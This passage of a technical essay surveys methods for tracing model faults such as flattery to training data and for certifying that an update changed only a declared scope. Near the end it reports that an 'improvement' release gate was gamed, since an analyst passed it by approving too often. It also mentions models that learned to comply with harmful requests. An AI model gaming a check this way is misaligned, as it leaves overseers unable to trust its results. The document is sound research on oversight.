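The easiest approach is to search for training examples that resemble the bad replies, but this can find examples that didn't cause them. For a model that flatters users, a search might find 300 conversations full of praise. If the model actually learned to flatter from a reward for agreeing with users, it would flatter just as much without those conversations. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) instead defines an example's impact by how the model's prediction would change if someone altered or removed the example.

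The direct way to test whether a training example caused a change in behaviour is to retrain the model without it. Testing every example in an update of 100,000 would take 100,000 retraining runs, and the results could still mislead. If 300 examples together cause the change, removing any one of them has almost no effect. Retraining with a different random seed also changes the model, which can hide the effect of a single example.

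### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the finished model. The score for a training example is

influence = −g<sub>test</sub><sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>train</sub>,

where g<sub>test</sub> and g<sub>train</sub> are the gradients of the loss on a test example and on the training example. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

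The training gradient gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian converts the push into a change in the weights, which is smaller in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on the other examples. Multiplying by the test gradient then gives the change in the test loss. A positive score means that giving the example more weight would raise the test loss. Some papers leave out the minus sign and report the effect of removal instead.

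Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and puts w exclamation marks in every reply. Nine training replies have 4 exclamation marks and one has 14. The loss on a reply with y marks is ½(w − y)², so its gradient is w − y and its second derivative is 1. Training settles at the average number of marks, w = 5.

If the ideal test reply has 2 marks, the test loss is ½(5 − 2)² = 4.5 and the test gradient is 3. The gradient for the reply with 14 marks is 5 − 14 = −9, so its influence is

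−3 × 1 × (−9) = 27.

Removing one of the ten replies lowers its weight by 1/10, so the predicted change in the test loss is −2.7. Retraining on the other nine gives w = 4 and a test loss of 2, a change of −2.5. The prediction is slightly off because it is a linear approximation and the loss is curved. Each reply with 4 marks has an influence of −3, so removing one would slightly increase the test loss.

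### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of an 8-billion-weight model has 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. The simplest approximation ignores curvature and multiplies the two gradients directly. K-FAC treats layers separately and replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this replaces about 280 trillion numbers with 34 million. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC's approximation. TRAK and TrackStar compress the gradients and estimate the curvature from the compressed versions.

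Another problem is that the formula assumes training has reached a point where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers usually stop earlier, and networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or curves downwards. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of removing an example. How well the formula works therefore has to be tested by experiment.

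### Checking the scores by removing data

Sindlinger's team trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained them again without any sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. If a model learned the construction or fact only when those sentences were included, they were probably the cause, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, while a simple keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the best results were 35% on one collection of text and 26% on another. With K-FAC, about two-thirds of the top sentences for facts from Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France.

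Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For two of the four constructions, the rankings were useful only when the researchers subtracted each sentence's influence on an ungrammatical version of the test sentence. An operator could similarly compare a training example's influence on a flattering reply with its influence on a neutral reply to the same prompt. Reproducing all the experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours.

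Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that attribution can fail when many documents teach the same fact. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of these documents that TRAK found fell from about 90% to below 10%. This is worrying for a product, where thousands of users may reinforce the same habit.

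Standard methods average a document's score over all its tokens, although only a few tokens may contain the evidence. The usual loss also makes those tokens harder to find. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds is log(p / (1 − p)). Once the model has learned a token so well that p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the log-odds gradient. Yu and colleagues therefore used the log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens. For six methods, this raised the share of correct documents found by between 35 and 72 percentage points.

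They then tested the changes on an existing benchmark by removing the highest-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how much its factual accuracy fell. A larger drop means the method found more of the documents the model depended on.

| Method | Drop with the original score | Drop with the revised score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients multiplied directly | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
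| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

TRAK used only the log-odds change, because its scores cannot be split by token. These are large improvements, but the main comparison of methods took about 2,400 GPU-hours. The invented facts also all had one-token answers, while flattery can be spread over a whole reply.

Other evidence is mixed. In *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each false fact and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often, and attribution did better than simpler baselines. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data in large language models.

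A more accurate method is to differentiate through the whole training run, which shows how the final model would change if each training example were weighted slightly differently. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this predicts the effects of removing data almost perfectly. The original method, *MAGIC* (2025), needs a forward and backward pass through the whole training run for each test example, so tracing 100 bad replies separately would take at least as much computation as 100 training runs. MAGIC also predicts the behaviour of a single deterministic run, which is another reason to make training repeatable.

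If engineers already suspect a group of conversations, they can more simply go back to the checkpoint before the update and rerun the update without that group. As a control, they can do another run with the suspected group included and a random group of the same size left out. Influence scores are then most useful for choosing which groups to test.

### Predicting behaviour before training

It would be better to find harmful data before training on it. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are a quick way to look for one trait at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method can find a trait's direction automatically from a plain-language description. The method averages the activations from replies that show the trait, does the same for replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other.

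An operator can screen a dataset by measuring how far the activations for each training reply lie along that direction, then subtracting the same measurement for the model's own reply to the same prompt. For example, if the flattery direction is (0.6, 0.8), a training reply with activations (1.5, 1.0) scores 1.7, and the model's own reply with activations (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.7. The difference of 1.0 suggests that training on the dataset's reply would make the model more flattering.

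This method needs no gradients for the training data, so it is much quicker than an influence function. However, it measures how strongly a reply shows the trait, which is not the same as how much training on the reply would teach a model that trait. It could also miss data that teaches a trait without showing it, such as lists of numbers that give a model a favourite animal.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, adds the missing causal test. The researchers studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model that had started to comply with some harmful requests during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers used a probe to flag the pairs responsible. Removing those pairs and retraining the model significantly reduced the harmful behaviour.

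These methods require someone to name the behaviour first. Predictive Data Debugging, which Goodfire published in June 2026, instead looks for everything that a preference dataset might teach. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested it mainly on Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 pairs. Its dataset-wide version works as follows:

1. Run the model on both replies in each pair before preference training, and record which sparse-autoencoder features are active.
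2. Group features that tend to be active together, and group pairs whose replies contain similar concepts.
3. Within each group of pairs, measure how much more often a group of features is active in the preferred replies than in the rejected ones. Subtract the same measurement for the rest of the dataset.
4. Discard results that change sign between two halves of the data, and rank the others by size.

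Suppose features for web links are active only in the preferred reply in 40% of pairs on sensitive topics, and only in the rejected reply in 10%. The difference is 0.30. If the difference is 0.05 in the rest of the dataset, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25, and training will probably teach the model to add links when it discusses sensitive topics.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared the predicted changes in features with the changes in the model's replies. The dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes (an R² of 0.9). Another version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an R² of 0.58, often for groups that make up only about 0.1% of the data, or roughly 260 pairs. The test used prompts from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for the requests that a product receives.

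The method found several faults in Dolci. In some pairs, the preferred reply complied with a harmful request presented as fiction, and the trained model refused fewer harmful requests. The model also invented more web links and praised users for nonsensical physics theories. One group of pairs taught it to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die, a behaviour developers would be unlikely to test for.

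Fixing these faults was harder than finding them. One remedy changes the reward from r to

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a reply shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the sign reversed to reward refusals, this was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion weights, without making the models refuse more harmless ones. But of the four faults that occurred only with particular kinds of prompt, the remedies produced a statistically significant improvement in just one, the invented links.

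Removing suspicious fan-fiction pairs did not stop the model from learning to write more fan fiction. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data from an earlier stage. In continual learning, the latest update may likewise only strengthen a habit the model acquired in an earlier one.

### What Silico offers during training

Goodfire is building these methods into Silico, a platform for designing and debugging models that it introduced in April 2026. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* describes Silico as an agent that takes a research goal, plans experiments, runs them on several machines and returns results that people can inspect. Silico's tools include probes, sparse autoencoders and data attribution. Goodfire says Silico can also check a model for undertraining, information bottlenecks and collapsed features before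 they affect performance, but the product page gives no accuracy figures for these checks.

The published experiments support narrower claims. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* says the method predicts which behaviours reinforcement learning will strengthen, but the tests used DPO, which learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas the model in an online system keeps producing new data. The company also describes finding and removing a planted habit of mentioning goblins, which appeared in about half of the model's answers after researchers altered the replies to 5% of the training prompts. In the paper, the researchers knew about the habit and used separate examples to find its direction, so the experiment is better evidence that the remedies work than that Silico would discover an unknown fault.

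In June 2026, Goodfire was still planning live views of what a model is learning during online training. Silico could therefore help with experiments between updates to a system like Composer, but no published evidence shows that it can trace a fault while the model is learning from users.

### Order and delayed effects

Influence functions treat training data as an unordered set, but the order can matter a lot in continual learning. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway to that example's target, which is 10 for example A and 0 for example B. Training on A and then B gives 2.5, while training on B and then A gives 5. Without A, the weight would stay at 0, so A's effect is twice as large when it comes last.

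Methods that follow the training run step by step can account for the order of the training examples. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) reduced these methods' errors by modelling the AdamW optimizer, and found that the remaining errors depended on the learning rate and the length of the run. Its experiments covered classification and language modelling, but not reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) studies attribution together with forgetting and loss of plasticity, but its controlled attribution test counted any example of the same kind of task as relevant, so it tested for resemblance rather than cause.

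An example's effect can also change over several updates. In a simulated moon-landing task, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, found experiences that seemed harmful after one round of training but helped in the long run. Their method follows a small change in the weights through later training steps. With one weight and the basic training rule, each step multiplies the change by

1 − learning rate × curvature.

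With a learning rate of 0.1, 3% of the change remains after 34 steps if the curvature is 1, and 97% remains if the curvature is 0.01. A harmful change can therefore last a long time if later data barely constrain the weights involved.

To check their estimates, Liu and colleagues removed groups of examples, retrained two simulated robots and let them collect new data. Over two rounds of training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method. These correlations are weak, but the estimates were still useful for filtering data. Across six control tasks, removing the experiences with the worst scores reduced the new data needed by an average of 42.8%. Filtering also reduced the toxicity of a 2.7-billion-weight language model more than three times as fast as standard training did. But Liu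 and colleagues looked at most five rounds ahead, which would be only 25 hours in Cursor's cycle.

### When the model influences its own training data

A system that learns from its users also affects the data it will receive later. Suppose Composer makes a bad edit, a user objects, and the next version becomes more careful. That version then has different conversations with users, and later updates train on them. If engineers replay those updates without the objection but keep the same conversations, they miss the effect the objection had by changing the conversations.

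Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, splits the full effect of an experience into two parts:

full effect = average effect with the later data fixed + effect of changing the later data.

Rege proves that the fixed-data part can have the wrong sign. In a two-round choice between uncertain rewards, an experience that improved the final model can appear to have made it worse when the log is replayed. No amount of replaying can solve this in general, because the logs do not record how the environment would have responded to a different model.

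If the model affects later data only through its choice of actions, engineers can correct for that effect using the probabilities that the original and altered models give to each action. That condition may not hold for a product, since a user who gets a bad answer may ask for something else next time or leave. The problem is smaller when updates are small. Rege shows that the error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided the model never becomes nearly certain of its choices. In the two-round robot tests, including the effect on later data barely changed the accuracy of Liu's method. Nobody has shown that this holds over months of product updates.

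### Rewards instead of labels

The most direct test of attribution for a language model in reinforcement learning gives a discouraging result. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, some replies containing "QZXBT" received a bonus reward. In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rewarded replies reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random replies had no effect, so the rewarded replies helped cause the behaviour.

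Influence-type methods seemed to find these replies more than four times as often as chance, but ranking training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, worked about as well. Training compared several replies to each prompt, and the model learned from them only when their rewards differed. The bonus created such differences, so large gradients mostly showed which steps had taught the model anything at all.

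For single replies, the AUC varied across three training runs, at 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 after a correction for how fluent the replies were. When Nautiyal generated new replies from the second run's checkpoint, the AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, close to chance. But the gradients of the trigger word's own tokens aligned with the behaviour in all three runs, so scoring tokens may work better than scoring whole replies, as it did for invented facts.

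*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses attribution to filter out reasoning that may be faulty even though it received a reward. This is an easier task, because a filter can improve training on average without identifying the cause of any particular fault.

Even perfect attribution to training examples could miss a faulty reward rule. Composer learned to make broken tool calls partly because Cursor had discarded the examples that should have been penalised, and a method that scores only the data used in training cannot find missing examples. If engineers suspect a rule, they can recalculate the saved rewards without it and rerun the update to test whether the rule caused the change.

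### Data that the operator cannot keep

Privacy rules or promises to users may require an operator to delete conversations soon after training. None of these studies tested attribution under that condition. The operator could keep a compressed gradient for each conversation. Nautiyal's compressed gradients each had 65,536 numbers, which take up about 262 KB at four bytes per number. An investigator could then identify the most influential conversations but could not read them to see what was wrong. Gradients can also reveal parts of the text they came from, so the compressed gradients might need the same protection as the conversations.

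Deletion also rules out the most reliable check, rerunning the update without a suspicious group of conversations, because the other conversations are gone too.

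## Testing whether an update changed only what was declared

When engineers retrain a model without the conversations that caused a fault, the new candidate may have changed in ways they did not intend. Developers normally run a set of tests, called a release gate, to decide whether to release a candidate.

### What ordinary release gates measure

The simplest gate is a benchmark suite. The candidate passes if its score on a fixed set of questions is not much lower than the incumbent's. Cursor checks each new Composer checkpoint roughly this way.

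Gains and losses can cancel out in such a score. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 medical exam questions and tested it on questions from other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points. Per 1,000 non-medical questions, their figures work out like this:

| Incumbent's answer | Candidate's answer | Questions |
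|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 44 |
| Right | Wrong | 33 |
| Wrong | Wrong in a different way | 22 |
| Right or wrong | The same | 901 |

The benchmark score rose by 11 questions, although 99 answers changed. Usama and Qadir found the same pattern in ten fine-tuned models published by other developers. These models answered 6–14% of the questions differently from their original versions, while accuracy moved by at most 1.7 points. One of them, adapted for Russian, changed 14.1% of its answers to English questions, and its accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

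A stricter gate counts the answers that an update turns from right to wrong. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains small language models on their own failures in production. It accepts an update only if at most two previously correct answers on a separate set of questions become wrong. In seven simulated deployments, the system always preserved or improved performance, while naive retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. The system also selects its training data carefully, so the gate probably explains only part of this result.

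A limit of two newly wrong answers is much stricter on a large test set than on a small one. An update that makes 3% of the correct answers wrong would pass about 81% of the time with 50 test questions and almost never with 500. Counting newly wrong answers also requires the right answers, which an operator rarely knows for live requests.

The third common gate is a trial on live traffic. The operator sends some users to the candidate and compares the two versions on averages, such as how often people keep the suggested code. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, describes such split tests as common practice. They measure what people do with the product, which no benchmark can. But each request goes to only one version, so the operator can't see what the other would have answered, and gains and losses can cancel out in the averages here too.

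In a shadow run, the current and updated versions of the model process the same requests, but users see only the current version's answers. The operator can then count how many decisions changed without knowing which ones were correct.

### Declaring a scope before training

Even a perfect update should change some decisions, so the count is useful only if the operator knows where changes belong. Usama and Qadir therefore ask the developer to declare in advance which inputs the update should affect. They call this region a declared change envelope. The procedure has four steps:

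1. The developer defines the envelope with a rule, a written description that a fixed model applies, or a score with a threshold, and publishes a hash of the definition.
2. The developer trains the candidate.
3. Both versions process fresh traffic, and the operator sets aside the inputs inside the envelope.
4. The operator counts how often the two versions make different decisions on the remaining inputs, and certifies the update if a statistical test puts the rate below a chosen tolerance.

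The hash prevents the developer from changing the envelope later without anyone noticing. Otherwise, the developer could see which inputs had changed and then declare exactly those, and every update would pass.

Let E be the envelope, and let d<sub>old</sub>(x) and d<sub>new</sub>(x) be the two versions' decisions on an input x. Three quantities describe the update:

mass: m = P(x is in E)

leakage: λ = P(d<sub>old</sub>(x) ≠ d<sub>new</sub>(x), given that x is outside E)

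containment: κ = P(x is in E, given that d<sub>old</sub>(x) ≠ d<sub>new</sub>(x)).

An envelope that covered all traffic would have no leakage, so the developer has to report the mass as well. If λ<sub>in</sub> is the share of decisions that changed inside the envelope, then the share that changed overall is

mλ<sub>in</sub> + (1 − m)λ.

For the medical update, medical questions made up 18.4% of the traffic. The update changed 22.1% of the decisions on them and 9.9% of the others, so the total is

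0.184 × 0.221 + 0.816 × 0.099 = 4.07% + 8.08% = 12.15%.

Containment is 4.07 / 12.15, or 33.5%, so two-thirds of the changes were on questions unrelated to medicine. A limit on total change would not work. Even with no leakage, this update would change 4.07% of decisions, so a 2% limit would reject it.

The test compares two models, so it doesn't need correct answers. But it also counts improvements outside the envelope as leakage, including the 44 newly correct answers in the table. The test can show where an update acted, but the developer needs separate tests to find out whether the intended changes were good.

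### How many inputs the test needs

Suppose the operator tolerates 5% leakage and accepts a 5% chance of certifying an update that leaks more. The easiest test fixes the number of inputs, n, in advance and passes the update only if no decision changes. It needs

0.95<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05,

which is first true at n = 59.

This guarantee holds only if the operator checks the results once. If the operator sees a change among the 59 inputs, runs more and checks again, each new check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that leaked 2%, exactly the tolerance, and recalculated a standard 95% bound after every five inputs. This procedure wrongly certified 33% of the updates.

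An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the operator looks. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the leakage is p. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money. After t inputs, of which S changed, the bettor has

M<sub>t</sub>(p) = ∫ q<sup>S</sup>(1 − q)<sup>t−S</sup> dq / [p<sup>S</sup>(1 − p)<sup>t−S</sup>],

with the integral running over all leakage rates q from 0 to 1. The top is the probability of the observed results averaged over every possible rate, and the bottom is their probability if the rate is p. If the rate really is p, the bets are fair, and someone who starts a series of fair bets with 1 unit has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The operator can therefore rule out p as soon as M<sub>t</sub>(p) reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted error. The upper bound on the leakage is the highest rate that the test has not ruled out, and the operator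 certifies the update when that bound falls to the tolerance.

If no decision has changed, S is 0 and the integral is 1/(t + 1). At 5% leakage and 5% error, the condition for certifying becomes

(t + 1) × 0.95<sup>t</sup> ≤ 0.05.

The left side is 0.0503 at t = 157 and 0.0481 at t = 158, so the test needs 158 inputs if no decision has changed and 210 if one has. Allowing checks at any time takes about 100 more inputs than the fixed test, but one unlucky result no longer ends the test.

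An operator who chooses a single tolerance in advance can do better with a one-sided version, which bets only on leakage rates below that tolerance. If no changes appear, this version needs at most 72 inputs.

These numbers assume that the inputs are a random sample of current traffic and were not used to train or choose the candidate. If some kinds of request later become up to three times as common, the share of traffic affected by leakage could triple. The guarantee also concerns typical inputs, so an attacker could still search for inputs on which the model's behavior changed. Formal proofs about the weights aim instead to cover every input in a defined set.

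### Splitting the error over a year of updates

A five-hour cycle produces 1,752 updates a year. If all of them leaked slightly more than 5% and each had a 5% chance of passing anyway, about 88 would pass.

The operator can instead accept a 5% chance of passing even one such update in the whole year. An equal split gives each update an error of 0.05/1,752, or about 0.0000285, and the condition becomes

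(t + 1) × 0.95<sup>t</sup> ≤ 0.0000285.

This takes 317 inputs per update when no decision changes, about twice as many as before. The probability of seeing no changes by chance falls exponentially with the number of inputs, so a much stricter error limit needs only modestly more inputs.

An equal split requires the operator to know how many updates there will be. To avoid this, Usama and Qadir give update number k an error of

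6α / (π²k²).

These shares add up to α even if the updates never stop. The first update needs 169 inputs, the 1,752nd needs 480, and after ten years an update needs only 573. Cursor's Tab handles far more requests than that every second, so a busy product could easily supply fresh inputs for each test.

Fresh inputs matter because a reused test set gradually influences the model. If the operator uses the same test set at every update to pick the best of four candidates, each later version depends partly on that set. Any correction must account for every sequence of choices the operator could have made, and after ten updates there are more than a million.

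The error budget limits the chance of a wrong certificate, but it does not stop permitted leakage from adding up. At one update every five hours, twenty updates with 5% leakage each could together change every decision outside their envelopes in about four days. This worst case is unlikely because later updates often change the same borderline decisions again, but adding the separate bounds does not rule it out.

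Comparing the latest version directly with a fixed reference gives a tighter bound than adding up the bounds for each update. Usama and Qadir applied four successive updates to Qwen, using a training method that limits leakage. The final model differed from the original on 4.3% of inputs outside all four envelopes. Adding up the separate bounds gave an upper limit of 12.0%, while the direct comparison gave 5.2%. But the direct comparison covers less traffic as more subjects fall inside some past envelope, so it cannot replace the test of each update.

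### How far real updates leaked

Usama and Qadir tested updates on models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, mainly using 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They treated the answer letter a model preferred as its decision. Their main experiments used LoRA to adapt a Qwen and a Llama model to medical questions, legal questions or a new company policy.

Only about 7–36% of the decisions these updates changed were inside the declared scope. None of the ordinary LoRA updates to the two main models could qualify for a certificate at 5% leakage.

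The policy update was the worst of the three. It was meant to teach the models to file science and technology news under business. It did so for about 83% of the articles, but reduced accuracy on unrelated questions by 7 to 11 points. In the training data, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" always option D, so the models partly learned to prefer the letter C. More than 80% of the unintended changes were to that letter. A test limited to news articles would have missed this fault. Shuffling the options during training reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% for Llama.

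If developers could predict where an update will leak, they could include those inputs in the envelope. A model that used the update's description to judge whether each question was in scope did about as well as chance at predicting which out-of-scope decisions would change. A pilot run with a quarter of the training steps usually predicted these changes well, with AUCs of 0.85–0.96 in seven of eight cases. But keeping leakage down to 5% would have meant declaring 19–40% of all traffic, which would make the declaration much less meaningful.

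Leakage closely followed the KL divergence between the two versions on inputs outside the envelope. Across 256 trained models, the rank correlation was 0.94. There is a mathematical reason for part of this. If g is the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its first and second choices, an update can change the decision only if

KL divergence ≥ g²/2.

If the incumbent gives its first two choices probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40, the gap is 0.15, and a divergence of about 0.011 can be enough to change the decision. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.03, the divergence must be at least 0.42. Small updates therefore mostly change decisions that were nearly tied.

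Developers can use this condition to screen candidates before the formal test. They calculate the share of inputs in pre-update traffic where the divergence is large enough to change the decision. Of 99 models where this share was below 10%, 93 later leaked less than 5%.

### Anchoring an update to the incumbent

If leakage follows divergence, training can penalise divergence directly. Anchoring adds a second term to the loss:

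loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence from the incumbent on anchor prompts.

The anchor prompts are ordinary requests without labels, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to the incumbent's decisions on them. Developers have long used similar penalties to reduce forgetting and unwanted changes. Usama and Qadir tested whether one could make updates certifiable, and with β at 1 the results were as follows:

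| Model and update | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, anchored | Intended gain in points, ordinary | Intended gain in points, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 1.6% | 82.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% | 8.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 2.7% | 83.1 | 83.9 |

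With the better of the tested settings for β, all six updates received a certificate at 5% leakage after 200 to 1,750 inputs. They needed more than the ideal case's 158 because some decisions did change. The researchers held out about 12,000 questions until the end, and retrained versions of all six updates also passed when tested on these.

Anchoring reduces how much the model gains from training, although the table barely shows this. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, ordinary training improved Qwen by 2.8 points, while anchored training improved it by only 1.5 to 2.2. Anchoring also preserves the incumbent's mistakes outside the envelope, so if the incumbent already flatters its users, the updated model will too.

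Simpler remedies did worse, at least for the policy update. Lowering the learning rate, using smaller adapters and mixing old examples into the training data either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change.

Anchoring works only if training reduces the divergence. When the researchers updated all the weights, as Cursor does with Composer, anchoring needed a learning rate of 0.000001. At ten times that rate, leakage stayed between about 12% and 20%. A Mistral model failed the 5% test in most attempts even with anchoring.

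The anchor prompts must also have the same format as the requests they are meant to protect. In one experiment, reinforcement learning improved a small Qwen model's mathematics but changed the substance of 36.3% of the short answers it gave to unrelated factual questions. Multiple-choice anchors reduced that share only to 29.4%. The share fell to 12.3% when the anchors included written questions and answers, and the model kept its gain in mathematics. Anchors for a coding agent would presumably have to include whole coding sessions, but nobody has tested this.

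### Why open-ended chat could not be certified

Since rounding can depend on the batch, even an unchanged model can disagree with itself. Usama and Qadir measured this by running each incumbent twice with different batch sizes. The rate of self-disagreement sets a floor, and an update cannot earn a certificate for less leakage than that. The ranges here cover the Qwen and Llama models, with multiple-choice questions as the main anchors:

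| Output | Unchanged model | Ordinary update | Anchored update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | 0.7–1.0% | 9.5–30.5% | 1.6–5.2% |
| Final answer to a mathematics problem | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% | 4.1–12.5% |
| Short factual answer | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% | 9.8–26.4% |
| Open-ended chat reply | 11.4–21.4% | 40.3–51.3% | 23.3–35.5% |

For chat, another language model judged whether two replies had the same substance, ignoring wording and length. The researchers did not check its judgements against people's, so some of the differences it found may be its own errors. Long replies are still especially likely to differ, because one different token early on can change the rest of the reply. No update could be certified for chat at 5% or even 10% leakage.

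Usama and Qadir suggest batch-invariant kernels as one remedy, but another of their results makes it doubtful that these would be enough. When they added a tiny random adapter to each model and kept the batches identical, the adapter changed the substance of 23.2% of Qwen's replies and 27.6% of Llama's. Almost any change to the weights, even a harmless one, may therefore alter about a quarter of long replies.

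A more practical approach is to reduce each reply to a decision that matters, such as whether the model refused, whether its code passed the tests, or whether it endorsed a false claim by the user. In the one test of this kind, the medical update changed 1.4–2.1% of decisions to refuse unsafe requests, compared with 0.3–1.0% for the unchanged models. Such a check would have suited the GPT-4o update if it had included flattery.

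Important subjects also need their own certificates, because a low average can hide large changes in one subject. One anchored update, which taught Qwen invented facts, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed about 90% of the answers to closely related questions.

A product like Composer has no narrow scope to declare, so its operator may do best to declare what must stay the same, such as refusals of dangerous requests, and treat everything else as the envelope. If only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 158 of them takes about 158,000 requests. Written test prompts would be quicker, but they would have to be kept out of the training data.

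### What went wrong with weaker gates

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) compared five release gates over a series of updates to two AI systems that decide whether evidence is strong enough to act on. One judged whether a drug product delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference product, and the other judged whether a new feature in a shopping app increases purchases. The updates changed the systems' settings and decision rules, not their weights, but the statistical problem is the same.

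The analyst's false-positive rate, or how often it approves a drug or feature when it should not, was supposed to stay within 5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds, after seeing how its earlier proposals had done. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each gate and later measured the true error rate of every analyst that had passed.

| Gate | Drug runs that exceeded 5% | App runs that exceeded 5% |
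|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Deploy if the analyst detects more real effects | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Test on the same simulated studies every time | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Allow only settings tested before the first update | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Test on new simulated studies every time, with a shared error budget | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without any check, false-positive rates reached 9.8% for drugs and 18.3% for the app. Checking for improvement increased the app's rate, which reached 81.7%. An analyst can detect more real effects simply by saying yes more often, so the check rewarded saying yes too often when it should have caught it. GPT-4o's extra reward from users' ratings had a similar weakness.

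The fixed set of studies failed when an update did harm in situations the set did not cover. It worked for the app because the harm from every bad update happened to show up in the stored cases. Reusing a test set also lets a developer fit updates to it, even unintentionally. In the extreme case, an analyst could give the right answer on every stored study and approve everything else.

New tests for every update solve that problem, but the chance of a mistake still builds up if each test has the same error. If every proposed version is faulty and has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within a week of five-hour updates is

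1 − 0.95<sup>34</sup> ≈ 83%.

The most successful gate, which Sun and colleagues call continual validation, therefore uses the same shrinking error shares as the leakage certificates. It freezes each proposed version, simulates new studies in which the right answer is no, and calculates an upper bound on the false-positive rate in each scenario. The version passes only if every bound is below 4.52%. The chance of ever deploying a version with a false-positive rate above that level is at most 0.5%, no matter how many updates the developer proposes.

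This gate still let the analysts improve. Compared with analysts chosen with near-perfect knowledge of the error rates, they reached 82% of the detection power in the drug studies and 96% in the app tests. Allowing only pre-tested settings was equally safe but reached 52% and 80%, because it ruled out new ideas. In one run, Claude proposed checking the app's results every day, which would have raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After the gate rejected this, Claude devised a rule that allowed an early launch only when the evidence was very strong, and the final version had a false-positive rate of 4.3%.

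The guarantee covers only the kinds of study that the researchers simulated. In untested drug scenarios, rates occasionally exceeded 5%, reaching at most 5.8%. A larger obstacle for most products is that the method needs an unlimited supply of new cases with known answers. Drug studies with no equivalence are easy to simulate, but realistic conversations in which everyone agrees on the right reply are much harder to generate.

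### What the FDA accepts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI declare changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one.

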